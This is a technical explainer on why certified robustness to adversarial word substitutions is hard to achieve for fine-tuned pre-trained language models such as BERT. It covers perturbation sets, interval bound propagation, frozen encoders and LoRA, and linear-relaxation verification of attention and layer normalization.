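# Why certified robustness is hard to add to pre-trained language models fine-tuned for downstream tasks

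## What is a robustness certificate, and what does fine-tuning change in a pre-trained model?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every altered version of a particular input within a stated set of alterations. Researchers first developed such proofs for small image-classification networks and extended them to text around 2019. Most people who build a text classifier now start from a pre-trained language model, a network that has already learned from a large body of general text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. Certification and fine-tuning developed separately and are hard to combine.

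*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a favourable movie review in which "best" may become "better", "made" may become "delivered" and "films" may become "movies". None of these swaps should change the sentiment, yet swaps of this kind can change a classifier's label. One model that the researchers trained in the ordinary way labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it as positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

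Suppose that twenty words in a review can each be kept or independently replaced with one of four listed synonyms. The review then has $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, variants. A machine that classified a thousand per second would need roughly 3,000 years to check them all. Testing a random million would cover about one variant in 95 million, and an attacker needs only one that the model misclassifies. Real reviews are longer. In IMDB, a standard collection of movie reviews labeled positive or negative, Jia and colleagues counted a median of $10^{31}$ variants per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$.

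A certificate covers the whole set of variants without checking each one. One method, interval bounds, computes a range that must contain the classifier's score for every variant. If even the worst score in that range gives the original label, no variant can change it. Another method takes a vote over the classifier's labels for many randomly changed copies of the text.

### What counts as certified

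The perturbation set $S(x)$ of a certificate contains the input $x$ and all the changed versions of $x$ that the certificate covers. A certificate for a classifier $f$ at $x$ is a proof that $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ in $S(x)$.

This definition doesn't require $f(x)$ to be correct, so a wrong prediction can also have a certificate. Papers therefore report two accuracies. Clean accuracy (some papers write "natural accuracy") is the share of unchanged test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that are both classified correctly and certified, so it can never exceed the same model's clean accuracy.

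Clean accuracy and certified accuracy can differ widely, so choosing a model by clean accuracy alone can mean picking one with almost no guarantees. In *UniT*, Ye, Yin and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier for Yelp reviews on top of BERT, a widely used pre-trained model, and varied how strictly the training objective required a margin against synonym swaps. With the most lenient requirement, the classifier reached 96.34% clean accuracy and 0.78% certified accuracy. With the strictest, it reached 89.57% clean accuracy and 89.18% certified accuracy.

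Surviving an attack is weaker than being certified. An attack is a search for a variant that changes the label, and a failed search leaves open that a better one would succeed. What one would like to know is the share of reviews that a model classifies correctly under every variant, and since enumeration is hopeless, Jia and colleagues bracketed that number on 1,000 IMDB reviews. From above they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 60 reworded reviews and recombines the most damaging ones over 40 rounds. From below they used certified accuracy. They ran both on three versions of a convolutional network, an older and simpler design than a transformer:

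| Training of the convolutional network | Correct after the attack (upper limit) | Certified accuracy (lower limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With four random rewordings added per review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With the certificate's bound in the training objective | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy of the network trained with added rewordings could be anywhere in a range of nearly 35 points. For the bound-trained network, that range is less than one point, but its clean accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% for the ordinary network.

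A prediction without a certificate may still be robust. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of proof methods for neural networks, distinguishes soundness from completeness. A method is sound if everything it declares proven is true, and complete if it never returns "unknown". Methods that rely on approximation scale better but are incomplete, so when their proof fails, the prediction may be fragile or the proof may be too loose. Most of the evidence on language models has this ambiguity, because low certified accuracy can reflect a weak model or a loose proof.

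In adversarial training, developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to withstand them. This often helps in practice, but it provides no formal guarantee, as Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) point out in *S-GBT*.

Certificates also differ in how certain they are. A deterministic certificate holds outright, provided that the mathematics and the code are correct. A probabilistic one holds with a stated confidence, say 99.9%, because it depends on vote shares estimated from a finite number of random copies. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unrepresentative sample led the procedure to certify a prediction it should not have. A valid certificate still covers every variant, not just 99.9% of them. Ye and colleagues observe that certificates for text are usually probabilistic because the models are so large.

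### Three perturbation sets for text

The first perturbation set, the one in the movie review, lists allowed synonyms for each word and lets any number of words change at once. For a text of words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it contains all texts $w'_1, \dots, w'_n$ in which each $w'_i$ is $w_i$ or one of its listed synonyms. The lists usually come from distances between word vectors, which represent words as numbers. Jia and colleagues took up to eight nearest neighbours of each word from a vector space built to keep antonyms apart, and at test time used a language model to discard substitutes that made the text implausible. They also fixed the lists relative to the original sentence. In the attack they built on, one swap could permit or forbid another, which made the set hard to define and therefore hard to prove anything about.

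Such a guarantee does not apply if an attacker uses a synonym that its list omits. Bouri and colleagues say it is often unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

A second kind of set limits the number of edits. For example, an attacker may change up to three words, or insert, delete and replace a few characters. In the strictest version, the new words can be anything. The proof gives a certified radius, which here is the largest number of edits it covers. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies large language models, reports the share of inputs whose radius reaches each given number of changed words. However, it combines the two kinds of set, because it draws its substitutes from a pool of synonyms centred on the dictionary WordNet.

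Changing three words arbitrarily can give a larger set of texts than replacing up to twenty with synonyms. In a review of twenty words and a vocabulary of 50,000, exactly three arbitrary changes give about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ texts, over a thousand times the 95 trillion of the synonym example. In some of these texts "best" has become "worst", and a good classifier perhaps *ought* to change its answer. The synonym set contains no such text if its lists are sound, but it does contain reviews in which all twenty words have changed, so neither set contains the other.

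The third set is a ball around the word vectors. The proof ignores words altogether and covers every movement of the vectors up to a distance $\epsilon$, including the great majority of points that correspond to no text at all. This is the standard set in work on images, where a small change of each pixel is a natural thing to worry about. For text it needs a translation. Ye and colleagues compute, for each word, the distance $d_i$ to its farthest synonym, and combine these into

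$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{d_1^2 + \dots + d_n^2}.$$

A ball with a radius of at least $\hat{R}$ contains every synonym variant, so a certificate for that ball also covers the synonym set. If each word's vector can move by at most 1, the required radius is about 4.5 for twenty words and about 14 for two hundred. A fixed radius therefore guarantees less for a long review than for a short one. The guarantee also depends on the scale of the vectors, because doubling them all doubles every distance without changing the words.

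Certified accuracies for different sets are therefore not comparable. For example, we can't tell from these figures alone whether a system with 80% certified accuracy against three word edits is more robust than one with 70% against full synonym substitution. Two synonym results are comparable only if they use the same synonym lists and test data. All three sets exclude paraphrases of whole sentences, except those that amount to a few permitted swaps.

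### The parts of a transformer classifier

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A classifier built on BERT, one such model, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in an embedding table. In the version that Ye and colleagues used, each vector has 768 numbers, so a text of $n$ tokens becomes a table of $n$ rows and 768 columns.

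This table then passes through a stack of transformer blocks, twelve in the base version of BERT. Each block has an attention step and a small feed-forward network. In the attention step, three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query with the key of every token gives each of those tokens a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's new vector is the weighted average of all the values. Replacing one word with a synonym changes both the values being averaged and their weights, for every token in the text. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

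After the last block, the model keeps a single vector, usually the one for a marker at the start of the text. This pooled vector of 768 numbers represents the whole review. Everything up to this point is the encoder. The head is a small classifier on top, often one linear layer that turns the pooled vector into a score for each label. For two labels, a linear head has $2 \times 768 + 2 = 1{,}538$ of the model's roughly 110 million weights.

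### What fine-tuning changes

The fine-tuning method that takes the least compute is to train only the head and keep the encoder frozen (unchanged). *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) did this to assess the quality of a French encoder, and trained the encoder and head together to find the full potential of the same system. Freezing often lowers accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), a linear head on a frozen encoder reached 69.9% on SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews, against 86.1% for full fine-tuning. On news topics, the gap was only four points. A head that used the same frozen encoder with a prompt reached 86.5% on SST-2, so the linear head's lower accuracy seems to have come less from what the encoder contained than from how the head accessed it.

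Parameter-efficient fine-tuning keeps the pre-trained weights frozen too, but adds a small number of trainable ones inside the encoder. Adapters are small dense layers between the existing operations of each block. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation and now the most common choice, leaves each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ in place and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

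For a 768 by 768 matrix at rank 8, $B$ has 768 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 768 columns. Together they hold $2 \times 8 \times 768 = 12{,}288$ trainable weights, about 2% of the 589,824 in $W_0$. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) lists 4, 8 and 16 as typical ranks. Users often apply LoRA only to the query and value matrices, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) did with BERT. Over twelve blocks, that comes to 294,912 trainable weights, less than 0.3% of the model.

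The correction can change every entry of $W$, but its rank is at most 8. After training, users can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and run the model without separate LoRA matrices. A proof method must then handle a full-sized transformer with ordinary dense matrices, even though LoRA training updated far fewer parameters.

Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights, including those in the embeddings and blocks. It remains common for encoders of BERT's size, but with billions of weights, the memory it requires is enough to lead users to choose LoRA instead. Good figures on which methods people use are scarce. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined downloads from Hugging Face, the main public platform for open models, and found that models made with parameter-efficient methods accounted for 0.7% of downloads up to 2022 and 8.8% in 2025. These figures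 include image and audio models as well as text models, and they exclude classifiers that companies train and keep private, so they are better evidence that the use of these methods is growing than of their exact share.

Users have little reason to avoid LoRA on accuracy grounds. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared it with full fine-tuning on an encoder that flags unsafe prompts, with 15 training runs each, and measured 84.45% against 84.07%, a statistical tie once each method had a suitable learning rate. In *UltraBERT-JEV* (2026), however, LoRA scored 4.6 points below full fine-tuning on a small language model. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) used LoRA to train a 27-billion-parameter model on 500 labelled examples per task. The model beat the best fine-tuned encoder on 9 of 13 task configurations and lost on none.

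Fine-tuning leaves most of the network untouched when it trains only the head. The same is true of LoRA and adapters, although a low-rank correction may still reach every block. These approaches conflict directly with certified training, because the methods that certify a network through bounds adjust all its layers together. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the obstacle there is that the available proofs don't handle transformers well. Ye and colleagues left interval methods out of their BERT experiments because they describe them as needing too much computation for anything beyond shallow networks and producing loose bounds in the last layers. The formulas in Bouri and colleagues, from June 2026, still cover only convolutional networks and LSTMs, an older design that processes a text word by word.

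## Why does certified training need to adjust every layer?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit of a network, layer by layer, up to the label scores. Developers can use it to certify a finished classifier or to train one so that these bounds stay narrow. The width of the final bounds depends on the weights of every layer, so a developer who freezes the encoder gives up control over most of that width.

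### From a synonym list to a training loss

Suppose a review contains "films", whose listed synonyms are "movies" and "pictures", and each word vector has only two coordinates. The vectors are $(0.5, 0.2)$ for "films", $(0.7, 0.3)$ for "movies" and $(0.4, -0.1)$ for "pictures". IBP takes the smallest and largest value in each coordinate, here 0.4 to 0.7 and −0.1 to 0.3. These two intervals form a box around the three vectors. The box also contains points such as $(0.7, -0.1)$, which isn't the vector of any word. Each position in the review has its own box.

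The box then passes through a linear layer. It helps to describe each interval by its centre $c$ and its radius $r$, which is half its width. For a unit with weights $a$ and bias $b$, the new centre and radius are

$$c' = a^\top c + b, \qquad r' = |a|^\top r,$$

where $|a|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Positive and negative contributions can cancel in the centre, but in the radius they only add up. With weights $(2, -1)$ and no bias, the centre is $2 \times 0.55 - 0.1 = 1.0$ and the radius is $2 \times 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.5$, so the unit's value lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The three actual words give 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9. The interval is valid but more than three times as wide as it needs to be, because it allows the first coordinate of "movies" to occur together with the second coordinate of "pictures".

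ReLU, a common operation between linear layers, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so IBP only needs to apply it to the two ends of an interval. For example, an interval from −0.4 to 1.2 becomes one from 0 to 1.2.

At the last layer, each label has an interval of possible scores (logits). IBP assumes the worst case, in which the correct label gets its lowest score and every other label gets its highest. If the correct label, "positive", ranges from 1.2 to 2.0 and "negative" ranges from 0.3 to 0.9, the review is certified because 1.2 is higher than 0.9. If "negative" ranged up to 1.5, the review would not be certified, even if no single variant of it produced both extremes.

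To train with these bounds, Jia and colleagues computed the usual classification loss $L$ twice, once on the ordinary scores and once on the worst-case scores, and minimized a mixture of the two:

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\text{ordinary scores}) + \kappa\,L(\text{worst-case scores}).$$

The gradient of the second term passes back through the interval rules to every trainable weight that contributed to the width. Full-sized boxes make this loss hard to minimize at the start, so Jia and colleagues shrank each box towards the original word vector by a factor $\epsilon$, and gradually raised both $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ from zero. Using full-sized boxes from the beginning lowered their convolutional network's certified accuracy by five points. An epoch of this training took two to four times as long as an ordinary one, but certifying 1,000 reviews took only five seconds. The genetic attack took more than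 three hours on the same reviews.

### The first certified text classifiers

Certified training for text began with two papers in 2019. Besides the convolutional network that reached 74.2% certified accuracy on IMDB, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM and a bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors and ignores their order. The bag-of-words model reached 68.9% and the LSTM 63.0%. On SNLI, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a bag-of-words model reached 72.7% and a small attention model 72.4%. With ordinary training, none of the five models exceeded 2.3% certified accuracy.

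In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed up to three synonym swaps or three typos per sentence on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2. Every variant of a sentence could still be enumerated, although one sentence had over 1.4 million. Their convolutional network, trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), classified 76.5% of the sentences correctly under every allowed combination of swaps, and a character-level version classified 73.1% correctly under every allowed combination of typos. The researchers tried only shallow networks and warned that the bounds would probably become looser with more layers.

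Both groups used pre-trained word vectors, so they already faced a mild form of the conflict between pre-training and certification. All the layers above the word vectors started from random weights, which IBP training could adjust from the first step.

Pure IBP training is no longer the leading method for image networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes the best current losses as mixtures of the network's output on an attacked image and its interval bounds. After training, a slower verifier splits the problem into cases to obtain tighter certificates. These losses still use IBP because researchers found that the loosest bounds work best *during* training, even though tighter bounds give better certificates for a fixed network. De Palma attributes this to the smoothness and continuity of the loosest bounds.

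De Palma calls the ordinary accuracy of certifiably trained image networks "still far from ideal". His method trains a teacher network on attacked images, then trains a second network to imitate the teacher's features while keeping its bounds narrow. This improves the trade-off between accuracy and certification. The second network learns the teacher's features but does not inherit its weights, because it is trained under the certified loss. De Palma tested only ReLU networks on images, but the equivalent for a language model would be to train a new encoder with the pre-trained one as its teacher.

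### How a frozen encoder can defeat every head

Let $B(x)$ be the box that IBP computes at the encoder's output for a positive review $x$, and $B(z)$ the box for a negative review $z$. To certify both reviews from their boxes, a head must classify every point of $B(x)$ as positive and every point of $B(z)$ as negative. If the boxes share even one point, no head can do this, whether it is a linear layer or a deep network, because it would have to give both answers at that point.

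In one dimension, suppose the encoder places the positive review at +1 and the negative one at −1, each with a radius of 0.8. The intervals run from 0.2 to 1.8 and from −1.8 to −0.2, so a head that checks the sign certifies both reviews. If two more frozen layers each double the radius without moving the centres, the radius becomes 3.2, and the intervals run from −2.2 to 4.2 and from −4.2 to 2.2. They now overlap, so no head can certify both reviews.

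Once two boxes overlap, later layers can't separate them. If the boxes share a point $v$, then after the next layer both must contain that layer's output for $v$. Certified training therefore has to keep the boxes of reviews with opposite labels apart at every layer. If a frozen layer makes them overlap, training the layers above it can't fix the problem. Boxes are easier to keep apart in real encoders than in this example, because two boxes with 768 coordinates are separate if their ranges don't overlap in at least one coordinate.

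It may seem odd that a layer could double the radius without moving the centres. Multiplying everything by two would double the distance between the centres as well and do no harm. But consider the matrix

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying $H$ twice returns the original vector, but the absolute values in each row add up to 2, so IBP doubles the radius at each application. If the positive review is at $(1,1,1,1)$, the negative one is at $(-1,-1,-1,-1)$ and both have a radius of 0.8, then after two applications of $H$ the centres are back where they started and the radius is 3.2. The actual outputs still lie within 0.8 of the centres, and checking the sign of one coordinate would classify all of them correctly. IBP can't prove this because its bounds don't capture how the coordinates depend on each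 other.

The effect grows with the size of the layer. In a layer with 768 inputs and random weights, scaled to preserve the typical length of a vector, the absolute values of one unit's weights add up to about 22. If all inputs have the same radius, one such layer multiplies it by about 22 and two multiply it by almost 500. Trained weights aren't random, and a transformer contains other operations with different interval rules, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the intervals can widen.

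Joint training can narrow the boxes in two ways. It can find different weights for the same function. For example, if it replaced both copies of $H$ with the identity matrix, the outputs would stay the same and the radius would remain 0.8. It can also make the network rely less on features that vary between synonyms. Suppose two reviews are at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, with a radius of 0.3 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. A unit with weights $(1, 1)$ produces centres of +1 and −1 and a radius of 2.3, so the intervals overlap. With weights $(1, 0.1)$, the radius falls to 0.5 and the intervals no longer overlap. The network then loses most of what the second coordinate contributed, which may partly explain why certified training lowers clean accuracy.

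LoRA lets a developer adjust the frozen layers somewhat, but probably not enough for certified training. If a 768 by 768 matrix preserves the length of every vector, as $H$ does, a rank-8 correction can cancel at most eight of its 768 independent directions, leaving about 99% of the sum of its squared weights. The correction might still rearrange the rest into fewer, larger entries, which would narrow the intervals, so this argument doesn't prove that LoRA is insufficient.

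Jia and colleagues came close to testing this argument. Their successful models passed each frozen word vector through a small trainable layer before computing the box. When they built the boxes directly around the frozen vectors instead, none of the convolutional networks they trained exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set, even though IBP training could adjust every later layer. A classifier that always answers "positive" would get about 50% certified accuracy, because about half of IMDB's reviews are positive and its answer never changes. Freezing just the first step therefore removed nearly all of the benefit. However, Jia and colleagues didn't measure whether the boxes overlapped, and a failure of the training procedure could have produced the same figure.

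### Fragile encoders and loose bounds

Boxes can overlap because the encoder is fragile, meaning that it maps some variant of a positive review and some variant of a negative one to the same vector, or to vectors too close for any reasonable head to separate. A better proof method would not help in this case because the guarantee would be false. The developer has to change the encoder, change the text before it reaches the encoder, or accept a smaller perturbation set.

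Boxes can also overlap because the bounds are loose, as with the matrix $H$, even though the encoder keeps the two sets of variants apart. In that case, a tighter proof might certify the same model without retraining.

Huang and colleagues exhaustively tested two ordinarily trained networks. The word-level network had a clean accuracy of 84.8%, and 69.8% of the sentences remained correct under every combination of up to three synonym swaps. The character-level network's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 10.3% when they checked every combination of up to three typos. IBP gave very loose bounds for both networks, even though the word-level network was much more robust than its bounds showed and the character-level network had little robustness.

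An attack can't show whether a network has few certificates because the bounds are loose or because the network is fragile. Huang and colleagues also trained a character-level network on attacked sentences, and it classified 74.9% correctly under the same kind of attack. Enumerating every allowed change lowered this to 25.8%. Without the enumeration, a developer who saw a high score under attack and few certificates might have blamed the bounds, when the problem was mostly the network's fragility.

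*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) introduced software that computes several kinds of bound for the same network, and used it to compare loose and tighter bounds on a transformer. The transformer, which was not BERT, had ordinary training on SST-2, and its clean accuracy was 82.0%. IBP, the looser method, certified 0.6% of the test sentences. Linear relaxation, which bounds each nonlinear operation between linear functions, certified 65.0% when an attacker could replace one word and 38.7% when the attacker could replace six. The weights were the same throughout, so the model was already robust on that 65.0% of sentences, and IBP failed to certify nearly all of them.

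Part of this gap arises because IBP ignores the limit on how many words the attacker may replace. Its box allows every word to change at once, so its result is the same for one replacement as for six. The linear method took the limit into account. With six replacements, certified accuracy is still 43 points below clean accuracy, and we can't tell from these figures how much of that difference is due to fragility. For an LSTM with ordinary training, even the tighter bounds certified nothing.

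### Full fine-tuning and forgetting

Full fine-tuning allows IBP to change every weight, which in principle removes the obstacle of the frozen encoder. But training still starts from pre-trained weights, which were never optimized for narrow intervals. Huang and colleagues found very loose bounds for every network they hadn't trained with IBP. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, cite earlier work on image networks that addressed the same problem under the name "exploded bounds at initialization".

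A simple calculation shows what such bounds do to training. Suppose that the correct label leads by $m$ points on the original review and that the interval for this lead has radius $R$. With two labels, the worst-case loss is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{R-m}\right).$$

For $m = 4$ and $R = 1{,}000$, the loss is 996. If training shrinks all the weights until both labels score zero for every text, the loss drops to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which is no better than guessing but far lower than 996. To get below 0.69, the network needs a lead larger than the radius, which is much harder to achieve than small weights. Those same weights store what the model learned in pre-training, so shrinking them a lot can destroy that knowledge before the worst-case loss contains any useful information about sentiment.

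Widening the boxes gradually is meant to prevent this. But if two layers alone multiply the width by 500, a schedule that raises $\epsilon$ evenly from 0 to 1 offsets that growth only during its first 0.2%. A slower schedule or more weight on the ordinary loss would help, but would also leave more time or freedom for features that the bounds must later penalize.

Adversarial fine-tuning provides related evidence, though without certificates. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT and its successor RoBERTa on reviews with adversarial synonym swaps. The weights moved further from their pre-trained values as training went on, and further still when the researchers emphasized robustness more.

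Distance from the pre-trained model doesn't by itself prove that a fine-tuned model has lost anything useful. Dong and colleagues therefore added a training term that rewards the encoder for keeping features that can predict those of the original pre-trained model. On IMDB, this raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 74.8% to 77.2%, and RoBERTa's from 70.3% to 73.5%. BERT's clean accuracy barely changed, from 78.1% to 78.3%. Simply penalizing distance from the pre-trained weights lowered BERT's accuracy under this attack to 73.9%, so the gain seems to depend on keeping the right features rather than on staying close in general. The gain is modest, but it suggests that ordinary adversarial fine-tuning had discarded something useful.

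A comparison across papers makes the loss look larger. Adversarially fine-tuned BERT, before the added term, was three points less accurate on unchanged reviews than the small IBP-trained convolutional network of Jia and colleagues. The two were about equal under a genetic attack with the same settings and a closely related list of synonyms. Yet BERT is ordinarily far better at this task. *SAFER* (2020), a paper on certification by random word substitution, reports that it reaches 91% clean accuracy on IMDB. Differences of a point or two between papers mean little, particularly when each attacked its own sample of 1,000 reviews. Still, robust fine-tuning appears to have removed most of the advantage that pre-training normally provides. These results don't show whether IBP fine-tuning would reduce accuracy more, though its requirements are stricter, since the weights must make the proof work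 as well as resist the attack.

### Retraining the word vectors

Moving synonyms closer together can shrink boxes that are too large when they enter the network. Huang and colleagues tried word vectors that other researchers had already adjusted this way, and IBP verified up to 33.2% more examples for an ordinarily trained network. Wang and colleagues trained the vectors specifically to make the boxes small. They proved that, for a fixed network of linear layers and functions such as ReLU, the largest distance between a word and its synonyms limits the width of the final bounds.

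Their loss pulls each word towards its synonyms in every coordinate. It also pushes the word away from randomly chosen other words until they are a set distance apart. Without this second force, chains of synonyms would draw unrelated words together, and clean accuracy fell sharply when Wang and colleagues made the distance too small. They tested the new vectors with a convolutional network on three datasets:

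| Training of the convolutional network | Certified, IMDB | Certified, Yelp | Certified, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with standard word vectors | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| New word vectors, then ordinary training | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| New word vectors with IBP | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

The middle row is remarkable because Wang and colleagues trained the layers above the word vectors without IBP. But they trained those layers for only one epoch, because further epochs lowered the certified accuracy. Small boxes at the input kept the bounds tight at first, but ordinary training gradually widened them. Keeping the guarantee through a long training run still requires controlling the later layers.

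Changing the word vectors does no harm in a convolutional network that starts from random weights, because no later layer has been trained on the old ones. BERT's blocks, however, were pre-trained with one particular embedding table. If a developer moves thousands of words in that table, each frozen block receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, and the distinctions between near-synonyms that it learned to use may be gone. The developer can train the blocks to work with the new vectors, but that means redoing part of the pre-training that made BERT useful. Smaller movements would do less damage but would also narrow the boxes less. A synonym can also have more tokens than the word it replaces, so that a box for each position no longer lines up.

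### What researchers have tried on BERT

Several papers state or imply that IBP is unsuitable for BERT, but they offer little direct evidence. *SAFER* describes the 2019 methods as not easily applicable to pre-trained models. It reports certified accuracy on IMDB of 87.35% for BERT with random substitution and 79.74% for an IBP baseline, but this compares two complete systems and doesn't test IBP on BERT. Ye and colleagues left interval methods out of their BERT experiments. Wang and colleagues write that their method can't generalize to BERT, citing an earlier paper on the loose bounds of attention layers, and leave transformers to future work.

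The comparisons also disagree on which approach is better. With the synonym lists of Jia and colleagues, Wang and colleagues report 69.20% on IMDB for the same random-substitution method on BERT, well below the 84.78% for their convolutional network. A small network trained for narrow bounds can match or beat a certified BERT on sentiment classification, and the ranking depends on which synonyms an attacker may use.

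Transformers can be trained with IBP. IBP certified 0.6% of SST-2 sentences for the transformer after ordinary training and 76.6% after IBP training, while clean accuracy fell by less than four points, to 78.4%. This shows that attention layers can learn to keep their intervals narrow, at least in a model other than BERT. It doesn't show whether a model can do so and still keep what it learned in pre-training. One way to test this would be to train two copies of BERT with IBP, one from the pre-trained weights and one from random weights. If both ended with the same clean and certified accuracy, IBP would work on BERT's architecture, but the pre-training wouldn't have helped.

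## Can a fine-tuned transformer be verified after ordinary training?

A developer can also fine-tune BERT in the usual way and try to prove its robustness afterwards. The classifier then keeps its clean accuracy and what it learned in pre-training. But ordinary training doesn't optimize the weights for tight bounds, so the result depends on how tight the proof is and how robust the model happens to be. Verifying only the small classification head would be much easier, but it would leave out how the encoder responds to changed words.

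### Checking every variant

If an attacker may change only a few words, a developer can simply run the classifier on every variant. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, point out that this takes polynomial time when the number of changes is fixed. If $m$ words each have $v$ listed substitutes, exactly $r$ changes give

$$\binom{m}{r} v^r$$

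texts. The method needs no bounds and never looks inside the classifier, so it works for a twelve-layer BERT as well as for a bag-of-words model. It is also complete, because whenever it fails to certify a text it has found a variant that changes the label.

With four synonyms per word and a machine that classifies a thousand texts per second, the check takes this long:

| Words changed | Sentence of 20 words | Review of 200 words |
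|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0.1 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Up to 2 | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Up to 3 | 76 seconds | 23 hours |
| Up to 4 | 22 minutes | 193 days |

An ordinary fine-tuned BERT can have exact certificates when sentences are short and only a few words are swapped. A verifier that computes bounds is worth using only when more words can change at once, or when the perturbation set is continuous, so its variants cannot be enumerated.

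### Two planes above a product

Linear relaxation replaces the two numbers that IBP stores for each unit with two linear functions of the input, one below the unit's value and one above it. Linear functions combine exactly, so two applications of the matrix $H$ would cancel and the radius would stay at 0.8. The method loses precision only where the network is nonlinear.

Transformers are hard to verify mainly because attention multiplies quantities that can both change when the text changes. Each attention score is the sum of the products of matching query and key coordinates. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) derived linear bounds for such products in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*.

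Let $x$ be the query's coordinate, between $x_L$ and $x_U$, and $y$ the key's, between $y_L$ and $y_U$. The surface $z = xy$ over this box is shaped like a saddle. Neither $(x - x_L)(y_U - y)$ nor $(x_U - x)(y - y_L)$ can be negative, and multiplying them out gives two planes above the surface:

$$xy \le y_U x + x_L y - x_L y_U, \qquad xy \le y_L x + x_U y - x_U y_L.$$

The same method gives two planes below the surface. Each upper plane touches the surface at three corners of the box, and at the fourth corner it is above the surface by the product of the box's two widths.

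For example, let $x$ run from 1 to 3 and $y$ from 2 to 4. The planes are $4x + y - 4$ and $2x + 3y - 6$. Suppose both coordinates depend on the same word, with $x = 2 + t$ and $y = 3 - t$, where $t$ is between −1 and 1. The product is then $6 + t - t^2$, which never exceeds 6.25. IBP gives an upper bound of 12 because it combines $x = 3$ with $y = 4$, although $y$ is 2 whenever $x$ is 3. The first plane has height $7 + 3t$, which gives a bound of 10, and the second has height $7 - t$, which gives a bound of 8. These bounds are tighter than IBP's because both planes preserve the dependence on $t$.

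*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes instead. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of directions in which the vector can move. Units that depend on the same word share directions, so part of the uncertainty cancels when the network subtracts one unit from another.

### Softmax, layer normalization and depth

Each transformer block has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. BERT's base version has twelve heads per block with 64 coordinates each. For a text of 20 tokens, the whole network computes about 3.7 million products of query and key coordinates, and a verifier has to bound each one with planes.

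The attention weights that softmax produces add up to one, but a verifier that keeps a separate interval for each weight loses this constraint. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights, which lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Based on the intervals alone, the first two weights could both be 0.5. But the only numbers in these ranges that add up to one are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the first weight is always larger. After softmax, the attention head multiplies the weights by the value vectors. Both vary, so the verifier has to bound another set of products.

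Layer normalization, which BERT applies after each attention step and each feed-forward network, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If the bounds include a standard deviation close to zero, the bounds on the quotient can become enormous. In BERT-tiny, a two-block version of BERT, Zhang and colleagues found that IBP produced intervals about $10^{15}$ wide at this step. The real outputs can't vary that much because, before the model rescales them with learned weights, no coordinate in a normalized vector with $d$ coordinates can be larger than $\sqrt{d-1}$, which is about 28 for BERT's 768. A verifier can cap its intervals there, but an interval from −28 to 28 is still nearly useless because a typical normalized coordinate is about 1 in size.

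Errors also grow from block to block. Loose bounds in one block widen the ranges that enter the next, and a plane's error is proportional to the product of two widths, so doubling both widths quadruples the error. On a small four-layer transformer, Zhang and colleagues passed a set of inputs through the blocks in turn and checked whether each token's largest attention weight stayed on the same token. They could certify this in 12.5% of cases in the third layer and in none in the fourth, although an attack had failed to move the largest weight to another token in 95% of cases in the third layer and 80% in the fourth.

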